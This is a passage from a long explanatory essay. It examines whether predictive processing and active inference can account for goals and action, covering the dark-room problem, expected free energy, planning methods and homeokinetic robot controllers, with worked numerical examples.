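If each unit of shivering raises the reading by one degree, then ∂s/∂a = 1, and the push towards more shivering in the first case is 1 × 1.98 = 1.98. In the reversed case the gap is a hundred times smaller but is weighted a hundred times as heavily, so the push is again 1.98. The body now estimates correctly that it is cold, and it starts to shiver just as hard. The shivering stops only if the expectation loses precision without the sensor gaining any. With precisions of 0.01 for the expectation and 1 for the sensor, the estimate is again 35.02, but the push is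 only 0.02.

In the reversed case, the estimate of 35.02 works like a belief and the figure of 37 like a desire, although the formula treats both as expectations. Precision therefore doesn't simply determine whether the system believes or acts. If the system could learn the figure of 37 by the same rule, that figure would fall towards 35 and the shivering would stop. Nothing in F prevents this, so whoever builds the system has to exempt the 37 from learning separately.

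### Acting and watching at once

Moving an arm is also hard to explain this way, because the sensations of a resting arm are evidence against the forecast that it is moving. Friston and his collaborators therefore propose that the brain lowers the precision of those sensations during movement. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, object that a single state can't represent both that my hand is by my side and that I would like it to be on the mug. Yet people can represent both, as they do when they correct a reach that is disturbed halfway through. Yon and colleagues accept that some levels of the brain may not separate beliefs from desires, but deny that this could be true of all levels.

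Vance makes the same point about the pathways. If the same neurons forecast the wanted movement and track the actual one, they must switch between the two jobs several times during a reach, and it isn't clear what stores the wanted movement in the meantime. He also discusses patients who have lost the signals from their muscles but can still move. Adams and colleagues propose that these patients can move because the whole forecast, with nothing to compare it to, counts as error and goes to the muscles. Vance replies that the muscles would then get a very different signal from a healthy person's, so the movements should be inaccurate. But one patient who reached with his eyes closed was as accurate as healthy people when he moved fast, and much worse at slow and natural speeds. Commands prepared in advance seem to explain this more easily, since feedback has little time to shape a fast movement.

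*Predictive coding and motor control*, by Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, explains movement without a false forecast. In his account, one learned pattern of activity in the cortex connects to two places. In one it triggers the prediction that a toe will wiggle, and in the other it triggers the commands that wiggle it. The brain tries out many such patterns and discards those whose predictions keep failing. The patterns that remain both predict a movement and cause it, so the brain doesn't have to maintain a belief that contradicts the evidence. Byrnes thinks other patterns predict a movement without commanding it, as when someone lies still while a masseuse moves their toe. To show how much of this is learned, he cites Ian Waterman, who lost his proprioception at 19. Waterman taught himself to walk and write by linking muscle commands to what he saw, and he collapsed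 if the lights went out while he was standing.

This is a simpler account of how prediction and command come to agree, but it doesn't explain why anyone would want to wiggle a toe, because discarding failed predictions favours any pattern that makes itself true, whatever it is about. The two-switch system that acted on its beliefs about itself had the same limitation.

### The dark room

If brains exist to reduce prediction error, why don't people find the most predictable place they can and stay there? In *The Dark Room Problem*, Sun and Firestone (2020) argue that the usual answers are weaker than they look. One answer is that a person in a dark, silent room would get hungry, but that person could predict the hunger perfectly and still do nothing about it. The philosopher Colin Klein had already pointed out that hunger is easy to predict: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die".

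Friston and his colleagues answer that surprise always depends on the agent's model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) distinguishes sensations that vary little from sensations that the agent's model makes likely. Suppose a woman's model gives a probability of 0.01 to finding herself in a dark room at any given hour. Her surprise at being in one is −ln 0.01 = 4.6. For a bat whose model gives the same event a probability of 0.9, the surprise is 0.1. The woman can therefore reduce her surprise by leaving, while the bat can stay.

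The answer works only if the woman's expectation stays fixed. Suppose her 0.01 comes from 100 remembered hours, one of them dark, and she updates it with each new hour. After 900 more hours in the room, 901 of her 1,000 hours have been dark. Her surprise has then fallen to 0.1, and she is as comfortable in the room as the bat.

Sun and Firestone grant that people would leave dark rooms if they expected not to linger in them. They worry that the same kind of explanation would fit everything else people do. People would dance because they predict that they won't stay still, and give to charity because they predict good deeds. Sun and Firestone compare this to B. F. Skinner's attempt to explain all behaviour by reinforcement. When Noam Chomsky pointed out that people talk to themselves without any reward, Skinner answered that they reinforce themselves, which could be said of any behaviour.

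In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) replied that these expectations are optimistic in a principled way. A body goes on expecting adequate blood sugar through a famine, which keeps the animal searching for food. To the charge of triviality, they answered that explaining a donation by a desire to be charitable is hardly more informative than explaining it by an expectation of being charitable. They also argued that their account can be tested, because once researchers have specified an organism, its surroundings and its initial expectations, everything else has to follow from reducing long-term error. This is a fair answer for blood sugar, since physiologists can measure the normal range without first watching what the animal does, but it is less convincing for charity, where nobody has specified the initial expectations in advance.

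Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) replied differently in *Curious Inferences*, arguing that leaving the room may increase error now but reduce it later, because the agent learns how its surroundings work. An agent that minimises error over the long run should therefore be curious. Sun and Firestone had already objected that people also ride rollercoasters and read poetry, and that Andy Clark, a philosopher on Friston's side, had acknowledged that not every motive comes down to useful exploration. Seth and colleagues conceded that their approach might not explain such cases in detail. They regard the principle of minimising free energy as a framework for generating testable models, not as a directly testable hypothesis. Their reply also works only if the agent can compare a future in which it leaves the room with one in which it stays, which the reflexes described so far can't do.

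In March 2026, a review of the textbook *Active Inference: The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* still defended the theory against the dark room objection, which the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith had raised again. As before, the defence was that surprise is relative to a model. That seems right, but it leaves open how the model got its expectations and why experience doesn't change them.

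### Contaminated water

Clark describes the desire to drink a glass of water as a prediction that one is drinking it. The prediction is false at first, and drinking makes it true. But a thirsty person could also remove the prediction error by predicting that they won't drink, which takes less effort than finding water. To rule this out, a defender might say that the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water" can't be revised. But it is then unclear how the person could decide not to drink after learning that the water is contaminated.

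Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024), in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, set out Klein's dilemma. A prediction has to resist revision to drive action, but it has to be open to revision for people to learn what is worth doing. Ordinary learning from evidence doesn't resolve the dilemma. A traveller who had gone thirsty in a desert for two days would have good evidence that he doesn't drink when thirsty, so his prediction that he does would weaken just when he needed it most.

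Adding exceptions doesn't help much. The prediction might become "when I am thirsty, I drink water, unless it is contaminated", but people also refuse water during a religious fast or a hunger strike, and they aren't born knowing about fasts. Sun and Firestone add that after enough exceptions, the prediction only describes what people do and no longer explains it. Someone with separate beliefs and desires can adjust much more easily. When they hear that the tap water is contaminated, they stop wanting it and can keep most of their other beliefs.

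A defender can answer part of this by fixing a deeper expectation, that of being healthy and hydrated, and leaving everything about how to get there open to learning. News of the contamination then changes what the person expects tap water to do to them, so they look for bottled water instead, and the fixed expectation stays the same. This works well for thirst, but not for the hunger striker, who overrides the bodily target itself. Vance also doubts that the idea extends to action in general, because most goals are far more flexible than a target for blood sugar.

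Van de Cruys and colleagues reply that expectations don't have to be fixed for ever, because their precision can rise and fall. Some bodily expectations are precise from birth, and others become precise through habit or by learning from parents and peers. In a hunger striker, a political expectation temporarily has more precision than the bodily ones. A child who sees herself as very good at maths, and then finds that she isn't, lowers her expectation, and what used to be a goal becomes an ordinary belief. They conclude that goals and predictions are not essentially different, and that which of them gives way is constantly being worked out.

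The maths example shows how someone gives up a goal that is out of reach, but it is harder to explain in this way why they would give up one that has lost its appeal. In the devaluation test, a rat that has become sick from the food pellets presses the lever less, even though it has no evidence that pressing has stopped producing pellets. If precision measures confidence, it is unclear why it would fall. Perhaps the rat now expects the pellets to upset some bodily state that it can't stop expecting to keep. But if precision falls simply because the pellets are disgusting, then it measures how much the rat wants them. Junker and colleagues argue that a later version of active inference, which ranks policies by their expected free energy, openly brings desires back by storing preferred outcomes separately from beliefs about the world.

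### The car that had to drive away from its goal

Evolution is an obvious source for a fixed expectation of blood sugar, but a plan with several steps also needs a source. Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, set out to show that an agent could learn such a plan without reward. They used the mountain-car problem, a standard test for reinforcement learning. A car sits in a valley and has to park at the top of a hill, but its engine is too weak to climb straight up. It has to back up the opposite slope first and use the momentum from rolling down.

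The experiment had four stages.

1. The researchers chose where the car should end up, as a probability distribution centred on the parking place.
2. They added artificial forces to the landscape, which depended on the car's position and speed. An optimisation procedure outside the agent adjusted these forces until they carried the car to the parking place, which included moving it away first.
3. They put the agent in the car with its ability to act switched off. Over 16 trials, a random push set the car moving and the forces brought it back, while the agent learned to predict the motion.
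4. They removed the artificial forces, switched off learning and let the agent act.

The car now failed to move as the agent expected, and the agent used the engine to make up the difference. The car backed away, gathered momentum, climbed the hill and stayed there. When the researchers added a varying wind, the engine cancelled its effect and the car's path hardly changed. As they lowered the precision of the learned expectations, the car at first rocked back and forth to build up more momentum than it needed, then wavered at the bottom of the valley, and finally gave way to gravity.

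The agent had learned which way the car should be moving at each position and speed. The wind result shows that this was enough to recover from a disturbance, whereas a recording of one successful run would be useless after a gust. Junker and colleagues therefore slightly understate what the agent learned when they describe it as having first seen the correct sequence of actions.

But the need to reverse was found by the optimisation procedure, not the agent. In the second stage, the procedure searched for forces that led to the right end state, and so carried information about the late result back to the early moves. Friston and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had done the hard work themselves. They allowed that it might be true, writing that "it is us that have desired states in mind, not the agent". They counted this in the theory's favour, since an agent that only has to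 learn to perceive doesn't have to optimise a policy. The result shows how an agent can absorb a policy by watching the world move, but it doesn't show that prediction can produce the policy in the first place. Friston and colleagues also gave the agent the correct form of the equations of motion, leaving it only the parameters to learn.

*Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* (2011) later solved the same problem without the training landscape. The agent found the parking place almost immediately, but the researchers had given it a cost function, so the goal again came from outside the agent.

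### Predictions, set points and the horizon

A *set point* is the target value of a feedback loop, such as the temperature chosen on a thermostat. Parr and colleagues treat the equivalence of the set point and the predicted state as central to active inference. By "prediction" they mean the sensory signal that the brain's model generates as the one that should be arriving now, so a prediction doesn't have to be about the future. They consider their view largely compatible with perceptual control theory, an older account of behaviour as the control of sensory input around set points, though they note that others dispute this.

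We can test whether the difference between a set point and a belief is only verbal by asking whether the number should change after it has been wrong for a long time. A forecaster who predicts sunshine on every day of a wet month should change the forecast, but a thermostat should keep its setting when an open window cools the room. By this test, the 37 in the temperature example is a set point, and the estimate m is a belief about the present.

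In the mountain car experiment, the agent's expectations about the car's motion began as ordinary predictions, which it corrected during training whenever they were wrong. The same expectations became set points when the researchers switched off learning and switched on the engine. Unlike a plain thermostat, active inference has a learned model that can turn one general expectation into detailed targets for many muscles. But once an expectation is exempt from correction, reducing prediction error no longer explains why it has that value.

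Like the thermostat, the loop makes the error larger if its action starts to have the opposite effect on the reading, as when the heater starts to cool the room. The equation for action contains this effect as the term ∂s/∂a, which is built into a reflex. A system could learn the new effect, but the reflex alone can't.

The expectations in such a loop can include speed, acceleration and further rates of change, which the brain can use to project a movement forward. Parr and colleagues say that this covers short distances into the future, enough to make up for delays in the nerves. For example, a hand moving at 0.5 metres per second and slowing by 2 metres per second every second will have travelled 0.5 × 0.1 − ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 0.04 metres after a tenth of a second, which is a useful forecast. Over a whole second, the same formula gives 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, half a metre behind the starting point,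 although the hand will really have stopped after a quarter of a second. More rates of change would help with a smooth movement, but the brain couldn't use them to predict that someone is about to take the cup away.

The mountain car shows the limit even more clearly. If the agent had expected only to be at the top of the hill, driving forwards would have reduced the error and reversing would have increased it, so the engine would have pushed the car up the slope until gravity stopped it. The car got further in the simulation because its expectations covered the whole journey. *The Anatomy of Inference* (2018) uses a separate kind of model, with discrete steps, to plan sequences of actions. Discrete models are not suited to controlling muscles, so the paper uses continuous models for the movements.

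If a gardener wants tomatoes in August, a fixed expectation of ripe tomatoes would give her a large error every time she looked at her empty window sill in March. No movement she could make would immediately reduce that error. An expectation that she is sowing seeds today would move her hands, but she needs some way to get from the first expectation to the second.

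## Choosing plans by expected free energy

In March the gardener has no prediction error for her August harvest, because she hasn't observed it yet. But she can use her world model to predict the harvest if she sows today and if she doesn't, and compare each prediction with the harvest she wants. Junker and colleagues trace this step in active inference to a 2015 paper by Friston and his collaborators. These newer agents rank policies by their *expected free energy*, a score that combines the distance between predicted and preferred outcomes with the uncertainty the agent expects to face.

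### Scoring an observation that hasn't arrived

Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, write the score of a policy π at one future step as

G(π) = E[ln Q(x | π) − ln P*(o, x)].

Here x is the state of the world at that step and o is what the agent will observe. Q(x | π) is the agent's actual forecast of the state if it follows the policy, while P* is a distribution biased to give high probability to whatever the agent prefers. E averages over the states and observations that the agent forecasts under the policy. This average replaces the missing observation.

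To split the score, write P*(o, x) as P*(x) × P(o | x), the preference for each state times the ordinary chance of each observation in that state. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

G(π) = E[ln Q(x | π) − ln P*(x)] + E[−ln P(o | x)].

The first part, the *risk*, measures how much the forecast differs from the preferred distribution, and is zero when they match. The second part, the *ambiguity*, measures how uncertain the observation would be even if the agent knew the state. An agent that plans over several steps adds up the scores for each step.

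The agent then turns the scores into probabilities, with lower scores getting more:

P(π) = e^(−G(π)) / Σ e^(−G(π′)),

where the sum runs over all the policies it is considering. Take the quiet and noisy switches again, and suppose the agent treats the switch as the state and the colour of the light as the observation. If it has no preference between the switches, both have a risk of ln 2 = 0.693. The quiet switch has no ambiguity, while the noisy one has an ambiguity of 0.693. The totals are 0.693 and 1.386, so the agent pulls the quiet switch two times in three. (Designers often multiply all the scores by a constant, which makes the choice more decisive.) This is the planning for predictability that lsusr expected from a predictive network. Training on prediction error didn't produce it, but this agent does it because a designer wrote ambiguity into its score.

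*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) uses a fuller version that also subtracts *novelty*, which is how much the agent expects to learn about lasting facts. With this term, an agent that had never tried the noisy switch would have a reason to pull it a few times.

### One world model, two choices

Standard implementations store the agent's knowledge and preferences in separate tables of numbers, labelled A, B and C. A holds the chance of each observation in each state, B holds how each action changes the state, and C holds the preferred outcomes. For the gardener, A would link red fruit to ripeness, B would link sowing in March to plants in July, and C would mark tomatoes as the preferred outcome.

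Suppose an agent can always see whether it has food, so that there is no ambiguity. According to B, policy 1 brings food with probability 0.9 and policy 2 with probability 0.5. If C puts a probability of 0.9 on food, the risks are

policy 1: 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.9) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.1) = 0

policy 2: 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51.

Now change C so that the preferred probability of food is 0.5, and leave everything else alone:

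policy 1: 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37

policy 2: 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.5) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.5) = 0.

The agent's choice reverses, although its world model is the same. The probability of policy 1 drops from 62.5% to 41% without the agent having to try that policy again. The devaluation test checks for this kind of change. If the two policies swapped their effects and the agent updated B, its choice would also reverse, which is what the other test checks for. The agent in the mountain-car experiment was much less flexible. Its learned expectations combined the destination with the route, so it would have needed new training to park somewhere else.

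A preferred distribution is an unusual kind of desire, because the agent tries to match the distribution rather than get as much food as possible. Under the first preference, a policy that was certain to bring food would have a risk of ln(1/0.9) = 0.11, which is higher than policy 1's. A designer who wants the agent to seek food more strongly has to put nearly all of the preferred probability on food.

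### Desires in all but name

Junker and colleagues argue that C contains desires, whatever the theory calls them. They imagine an agent that prefers seeing red to seeing blue, in a world where everything is blue. As the agent explores, its A table changes to predict blue everywhere, but its C table still encodes a preference for red. The agent's expectations and preferences can therefore change independently, which is enough for the ordinary distinction between beliefs and desires that philosophers associate with David Hume.

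This separation solves much of the problem that fixed expectations had with contaminated water and thirsty travellers. After two days in a desert, the agent can learn that water is scarce without wanting it less.

Friston and his collaborators describe preferred outcomes as those the agent expects to bring about by its behaviour. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) still calls preferred outcomes prior beliefs. On this view, the agent in the blue world believes that it is the sort of creature that sees red, and acts accordingly. The view is attractive because a single kind of state, belief, would then explain perception, learning and action.

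Junker and colleagues answer that "belief" is a technical term here for any probability distribution, and that its role depends on how the rest of the system uses it. Calling a distribution a belief therefore doesn't tell us whether it should be revised to fit the world or the world should be changed to fit it. The test that separated the weather forecaster from the thermostat supports their view. Seeing a thousand blue walls is good evidence against a prediction of red in A but no reason to change C, so C works as a set point.

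Some defenders appeal to the *free energy principle*, the claim that anything that persists will at least appear to model its surroundings and minimise free energy. They conclude that if this is true of everything, there are no goals or rewards as such. But Junker and colleagues point out that a principle that describes rocks, oil drops and people equally well may put no limits on the mechanisms inside them. The mechanism inside a person could therefore include desires. Research on predictive world models also distinguishes beliefs from preferences. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) notes that models of how beliefs change leave out the preferences and policy evaluation that a full active inference agent needs.

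### Does the score follow from the theory?

If expected free energy were just free energy applied to the future, a system that minimises free energy would arguably have to use it to plan. The usual argument is that an agent has beliefs about its own policies, and that everything about the agent changes in ways that reduce free energy. It can therefore only consistently believe that it will choose policies that keep free energy low.

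Millidge and colleagues object that this doesn't tell us which future quantity to use. They propose a more natural candidate, the *free energy of the future*:

F(π) = E[ln Q(x | o) − ln P*(o, x)].

The new quantity differs from expected free energy only in its first term. Like ordinary free energy, it uses the agent's belief after the observation instead of its forecast before it. It is also never smaller than the expected surprise, as should be true of a free energy. Expected free energy is usually smaller than the expected surprise, so reducing it doesn't guarantee that surprise will fall.

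The two quantities differ by exactly the information that the agent expects to gain. For example, a sign that reveals which of two equally likely places holds food provides ln 2 = 0.693 of information. Expected free energy gives the agent a credit of 0.693 for reading the sign, relative to the free energy of the future. Millidge and colleagues show that the latter treats information gain as a cost, so that an agent minimising it pursues its preferences while exploring as little as possible. They conclude that curiosity is in expected free energy by construction and doesn't follow from minimising free energy. (They allow that the versions of active inference for continuous time may behave differently.)

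"Whence the Expected Free Energy?" proposes minimising the distance between the future the agent predicts and the one it desires. This keeps the drive to explore, and the quantity becomes ordinary free energy once the observation arrives, so the agent could use it for both perception and planning. But the agent needs an unbiased model of the world and a copy biased towards what it wants, so the goal still has to be supplied separately.

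More recent work has tried to derive expected free energy from ordinary free energy. The first version of *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025) claimed to restore the alignment between planning and the free energy principle, and Nuijten and colleagues published a revised derivation in 2026. They start with ordinary free energy for a model of the future, then add a distribution of preferred states and three "epistemic priors", extra distributions that favour flexible, clear and informative futures. With suitable priors, the total becomes the average expected free energy of the policies plus a penalty for changing beliefs.

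This proves that an agent can plan with expected free energy using the same mathematics as perception. An agent minimising free energy may not have to plan this way, because Nuijten and colleagues say they constructed the priors to produce expected free energy. They also supplied the preferences.

Their first experiment is consistent with the criticism by Millidge and colleagues. An agent started at the centre of a small T-shaped maze with a reward in one of its two arms. A sign below the junction showed which arm held the reward. The agent's preferences gave a probability of about 0.65 to reaching the rewarded arm. With the epistemic priors, the agent read the sign and found the reward in all 200 runs. Two versions without these priors never read the sign and found the reward in 48% and 52% of runs, no better than guessing.

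### When preferences are flat or learned

In the food example, a preferred probability of 0.5 means that the agent has no preference between eating and not eating. It still favours policy 2, because flat preferences make risk lowest for the policy whose outcome is most uncertain. Nuijten and colleagues interpret this tendency as a preference for flexibility. Together with the ambiguity and novelty terms, it draws the agent towards varied states that it can observe clearly and learn from. Such an agent would leave the dark room, but without aiming for any particular state.

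Junker and colleagues discuss simulations from 2021 in which Noor Sajid and collaborators let an agent acquire its own preferences. The agent first explored without preferences. In a second phase, it counted the outcomes it observed and came to prefer those it met more often. It gradually stopped exploring and sought them out. In an environment where it ran into obstacles more often than the goal, it learned to seek the obstacles.

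Junker and colleagues compare this agent to a visitor in an Italian village who orders at random, happens to get spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, concludes that he must like it, and eats it for the rest of his life. A person can tell after one bite that a dish is bad, but counting meals doesn't distinguish good dishes from bad ones. In the same way, the agent would come to prefer blue in the blue world.

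Of the active inference agents here, this one comes closest to the strictest reading of "prediction alone", because no engineer chose its goal. This achievement is limited, though, because the goal only reflects which outcomes were common, and the agent's preferences drift towards what it expects. For preferences to change independently of frequency, as a rat's do when food makes it sick, the agent needs another signal of good and bad, such as the reward in reinforcement learning.

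Most designers write the preferences themselves. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) compares agents in a grid of nine squares and finds that, even in this tiny world, performance depends on how the designer specifies the preferred distribution, including whether they use "goal shaping", which gives the agent intermediate goals. With goal shaping, the designer has already partly connected early steps to a late result.

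### A million policies

An agent with a goal and a good world model can still have too many plans to compare. If it can take four actions at each of ten steps, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible action sequences, or policies. With twenty steps, there are about 1.1 trillion. *Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference* (2025) describes scoring every sequence as intractable for real robots, which can make far more than four movements.

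*Tree search* saves work because many policies begin the same way. The planner scores each shared beginning once, extends the promising branches and drops the rest. It may drop a branch that looks bad early but turns out well, such as reversing a weak car away from the hill.

Comparing fixed sequences of actions can also make an agent reject a good route. Suppose a short passage leads to the goal, but either its left or its right exit is blocked, and the agent can see which only once it is inside. "Enter, then go left" and "enter, then go right" each fail half the time. A planner that scores only fixed sequences may therefore choose a long detour, even though entering, looking and then taking the open exit would always work. Planning again after each step doesn't help, because by then the agent has already decided against entering.

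*Sophisticated inference*, which Friston and his collaborators introduced in 2021, solves this by branching over future observations as well as actions. The agent works out what it would believe after each possible observation and what it would then do. The gardener does the same when she keeps back some seeds in case of frost. Branching over observations makes the tree larger. If each of the four actions can lead to two observations, ten steps give 8¹⁰ branches, more than a billion.

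Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, tested how much this matters. Their agent moves around a ring of five places, and a sign reveals which of two places is the goal. The agent scores 1 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for ending in a wrong place, or it can settle for a safe spot worth 0.33. After reading the sign, it lands at a random place on the ring, so no fixed list of moves will take it from the sign to the goal.

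Sophisticated inference got the best outcome in 95 of 100 runs. The planner that scored fixed sequences did so in only 12, even though it replanned at every step. A third agent used no tree search but let its planned actions depend on the states it might reach, and it succeeded in 98 runs. When the researchers removed that dependence, it read the sign in every run but succeeded in only one. An agent therefore had to plan its reactions to succeed reliably, with or without tree search. In experiments by Nuijten and colleagues with slightly different settings, the fixed-sequence planner had a 61% success rate, so the size of its disadvantage varies a good deal.

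*Hierarchy* shortens the sequences themselves. A hundred movements with four options each give about 10⁶⁰ policies. If the agent instead picks ten skills in a row from a menu of four, and each skill consists of ten movements, there are about a million sequences of skills and a million ways to carry out each of the ten skills, or roughly 11.5 million options in total. This reduction depends on having skills that fit together, because an agent can't discover a good sequence of movements that its menu rules out.

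*Mobile Manipulation with Active Inference for Long-Horizon Rearrangement Tasks* (Pezzato, Çatal and colleagues, 2025) presents a robot controller in which the action chosen at one level becomes the preference of the level below. The top level selects the action of picking up the bowl, and the level beneath it selects a direction of approach. The lowest level then moves the wheels and arm by reducing the gap between their current and target positions. The gardener's two expectations are linked in the same way. She chooses to sow by comparing futures, and the expectation of sowing then moves her hands.

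### What the successful agents were given

Pezzato and colleagues tested their robot in simulated flats, on tasks such as fetching a bowl from a closed drawer and an apple from a closed fridge and putting both on a table. Over three such tasks it averaged 66.5% success, against 54.7% for the best earlier method, which had trained each of seven skills for 100 million steps. The gap was widest on the drawer and fridge task, at 50% against 29%. The robot could also recover from some failures, for example by trying to grasp an object from another side.

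But it received the starting position and destination of every object, along with a floor map and the state of the doors and drawers. Engineers had tuned each skill by hand as a fixed sequence of targets, and a conventional path-finding algorithm planned the routes. The result is good evidence that active inference can coordinate a long task, but weaker evidence that it can find the task's structure, since the engineers supplied most of that.

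Nuijten and colleagues gave their agent less help with the sequence. In a small grid of two rooms, it had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, seeing only the nine squares around it and planning 20 steps ahead. They provided the rules of the environment and the preference for the goal. Minimising free energy with that preference alone succeeded in only 4% of runs. This method tends to produce plans that rely on luck, because it treats the goal as already reached and infers what probably happened on the way. Correcting for this raised success to 89%. The version with epistemic priors also reached 89%, so its extra drive to explore made no difference here, probably because the agent came across the key and the door while moving about anyway.

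*AXIOM* (2025) describes an agent that learns its world model from a video game's screen. The agent divides each picture into objects, learns how they move and what happens when they meet, and compares imagined sequences of actions. Its designers built in the assumption that the world consists of objects that move in simple ways. The agent prefers outcomes that earn the game's reward, so its goal comes from the same source as a reinforcement learner's.

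The test consisted of ten simple games with 10,000 steps of play in each. AXIOM's average total was higher than those of two strong reinforcement learners, BBF and DreamerV3, in six games. It equalled the better of them in two and was below both in the other two, although the paper's text describes it as at least equal to them in every game. Some of the wins were large. In a game called Gold, AXIOM scored 190, while the others scored −26 and −21. This is impressive for a system with at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with DreamerV3's 420 million.

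Curiosity helped less than one might expect from the theory. Without the term for information gain, the average score was higher in eight of the ten games, though many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. In the game Cross, the average rose from −68 to −7 when the term was removed. Seeking information can lead an agent into states that are informative but lower its score, and 10,000 steps may be too few for what it learns to make up the loss.

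The researchers had also designed the games so that success wouldn't depend on complex credit assignment, so the games test fast learning better than long-term planning. Comparable tests of long plans are still scarce. According to *Distributional Active Inference* (2026), most practical agents of this kind rely on learned world models and often on explicit lookahead. *JAXbounce* (2026) reported in October that there was still no common benchmark for agents that deal with continuous quantities such as position and speed, and proposed one based on a game like Pong.

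## Robots that learn to move with no goal given

The active inference agents that completed long tasks worked towards preferences people had supplied. Some roboticists leave preferences out. They connect a robot's sensors to its motors through a small neural network, add a rule that changes the network's connections, and watch how the robot moves. The robot gets no reward, target or demonstration. If learning from its own predictions were enough to give a system goals, these robots should show goal-directed behaviour.

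### A camera that stands still

The most literal version of the idea is a controller that picks whichever action leads to the smallest prediction error. Bliek (2013), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Visuomotor Prediction of Autonomous Agents*, tried this with a simulated camera that saw a small patch of a greyscale picture. At each of 5,000 steps, the camera could move one pixel up, down, left or right, or stay still, and a neural network predicted the next view. The controller had a 20% chance of acting at random, and otherwise repeated the recent command that had coincided with the lowest error.

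The camera mostly stood still. A view that changes only by a little noise is easy to predict, and this controller had the lowest error of the four that Bliek compared. But its network was trained little on the rest of the picture. This is an example of the dark-room problem, and the controller had no fixed expectation that would have made the camera move again.

### Making stillness unstable

*Homeokinesis*, developed by the roboticists Ralf Der, Georg Martius, Michael Herrmann and others, is a learning principle that keeps a robot moving while its sensations stay roughly predictable. *Deep recurrent neural networks for self-organising robot control* (Smith, Dharmadi and colleagues, 2019) describes a version that repeats the following steps many times a second.

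1. A controller turns the current sensor reading x into a motor command y.
2. A *forward model*, which is a world model that looks one step ahead, predicts the next reading from the command.
3. The next reading arrives. Its difference from the prediction is the prediction error ξ, and the forward model changes its connections to make such errors smaller.
4. The system then traces the error back. It works out how far the earlier reading would have had to shift for the model to predict what actually arrived. Call this shift η.
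5. The controller changes its own connections to make η² smaller. This quantity is the *time-loop error*.

Let J be how strongly a small change in one reading changes the prediction of the next. For a single joint, η = ξ / J, so the time-loop error is

E = ξ² / J².

The robot can make E small by moving so that its sensations are predictable, which keeps ξ small, or by making J large, so that what it does next depends strongly on what it senses now. If it ignores its sensors and keeps still, J is near zero, and dividing by J makes E very large even when ξ is tiny.

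Suppose a joint receives the command y = tanh(Cx), where x is its current angle and C is the strength of the connection. The function tanh leaves small numbers almost unchanged and squeezes large ones into the range from −1 to 1. The joint moves freely, so its next angle is the command plus a small disturbance, and the forward model has already learned this. With C = 0.5, a knock of 0.1 shrinks to about 0.05 after one step and 0.025 after two, and the joint comes to rest. Near rest, J is about equal to C, so a disturbance of 0.01 gives a time-loop error of (0.01 / 0.5)² = 0.0004 with C = 0.5, but only 0.0001 with C = 1. The prediction error is 0.01 in both cases, so minimising it would not favour either value of C.

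For this joint, the general update rule that Smith and colleagues give reduces to

ΔC = ε η² (1/C − 2xy),

where ε is the learning rate. Near rest, x and y are almost zero and only the 1/C term counts, so C grows. Once it passes 1, the joint amplifies disturbances instead of damping them. At C = 1.1, for example, 0.01 becomes 0.011 and then 0.0121. The movement grows until tanh flattens out. Further changes in the reading then make little difference to the command, J falls, and the second term pushes C back down.

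The two terms balance when C is about 1.19, with the joint at roughly 0.65 of its full range. But the full controller also adds an adjustable constant to Cx, and learning moves this constant in the direction opposite to the joint's present position until the joint flips to the other side. Then the same thing happens in reverse. Der and Martius (2011), in *From Fixed-Point Flows to Hysteresis Oscillators*, study this one-dimensional case to understand how the learning itself produces varied behaviour.

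In the two-switch example, an error at step 2 never reached the choice at step 1. Here the error does reach the controller, because the calculation uses a model of how motor commands affect the sensors, but it reaches back only one step. Only the forward model minimises the prediction error ξ itself. The division by J drives the controller towards activity, which accurate prediction alone would not do.

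### An hour in the life of a simulated dog

In *Artificial Life from the Principle of Homeokinesis*, Der (2008) tried the rule on simulated dogs, snakes and humanoids that could sense only their own joint angles. One dog started motionless, then began to move its legs more or less at random, and after about an hour it was jumping and hopping on its hind legs. Der also hung a dog in the air, with motors so weak that its legs could move far only by swinging. After 20 to 50 minutes the legs were swinging at the same frequency, in step or in opposition. The motor neurons had no direct connections to one another, so this coordination came from the sensors and the physics of the body.

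Another dog started in the middle of three square enclosures, one inside the other, with higher barriers further out. About an hour later it reached the outermost barrier, and after several minutes of probing it climbed out. According to Der, the dog "has no aim of surmounting any barrier", even though it seemed to be trying to escape. It often turned back. The rule favours movements that stay in close contact with objects like the barrier, and a dog that keeps working its legs over a barrier will sometimes end up on the far side.

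None of these patterns was permanent. In the humanoid experiments, Der added a second network that learned the patterns and fed them back so that they would recur. The humanoid did push-ups, rolled over and occasionally jumped to its feet. After 10 to 20 hours, it had fewer kinds of movement than at the start, but each lasted longer.

Smith and colleagues stacked several homeokinetic controllers, so that each treated the one below as its environment, and measured how much of a hilly landscape a wheeled robot visited in 20 minutes. The robot covered 84% with one layer, 94% with five and 80% with seven. On steeper hills, the figures were 67%, 82% and 74%. Up to a point, adding layers helped the robot avoid getting stuck in repetitive behaviour, but it didn't give the robot a goal to move towards.

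### Chaining together what changes together

Der and Martius (2015), in *A novel plasticity rule can explain the development of sensorimotor intelligence*, introduced a simpler rule called *differential extrinsic plasticity*. Let C_ij be the connection from sensor j to motor i. The rule is

τ × (rate of change of C_ij) = u_i × v_j − C_ij.

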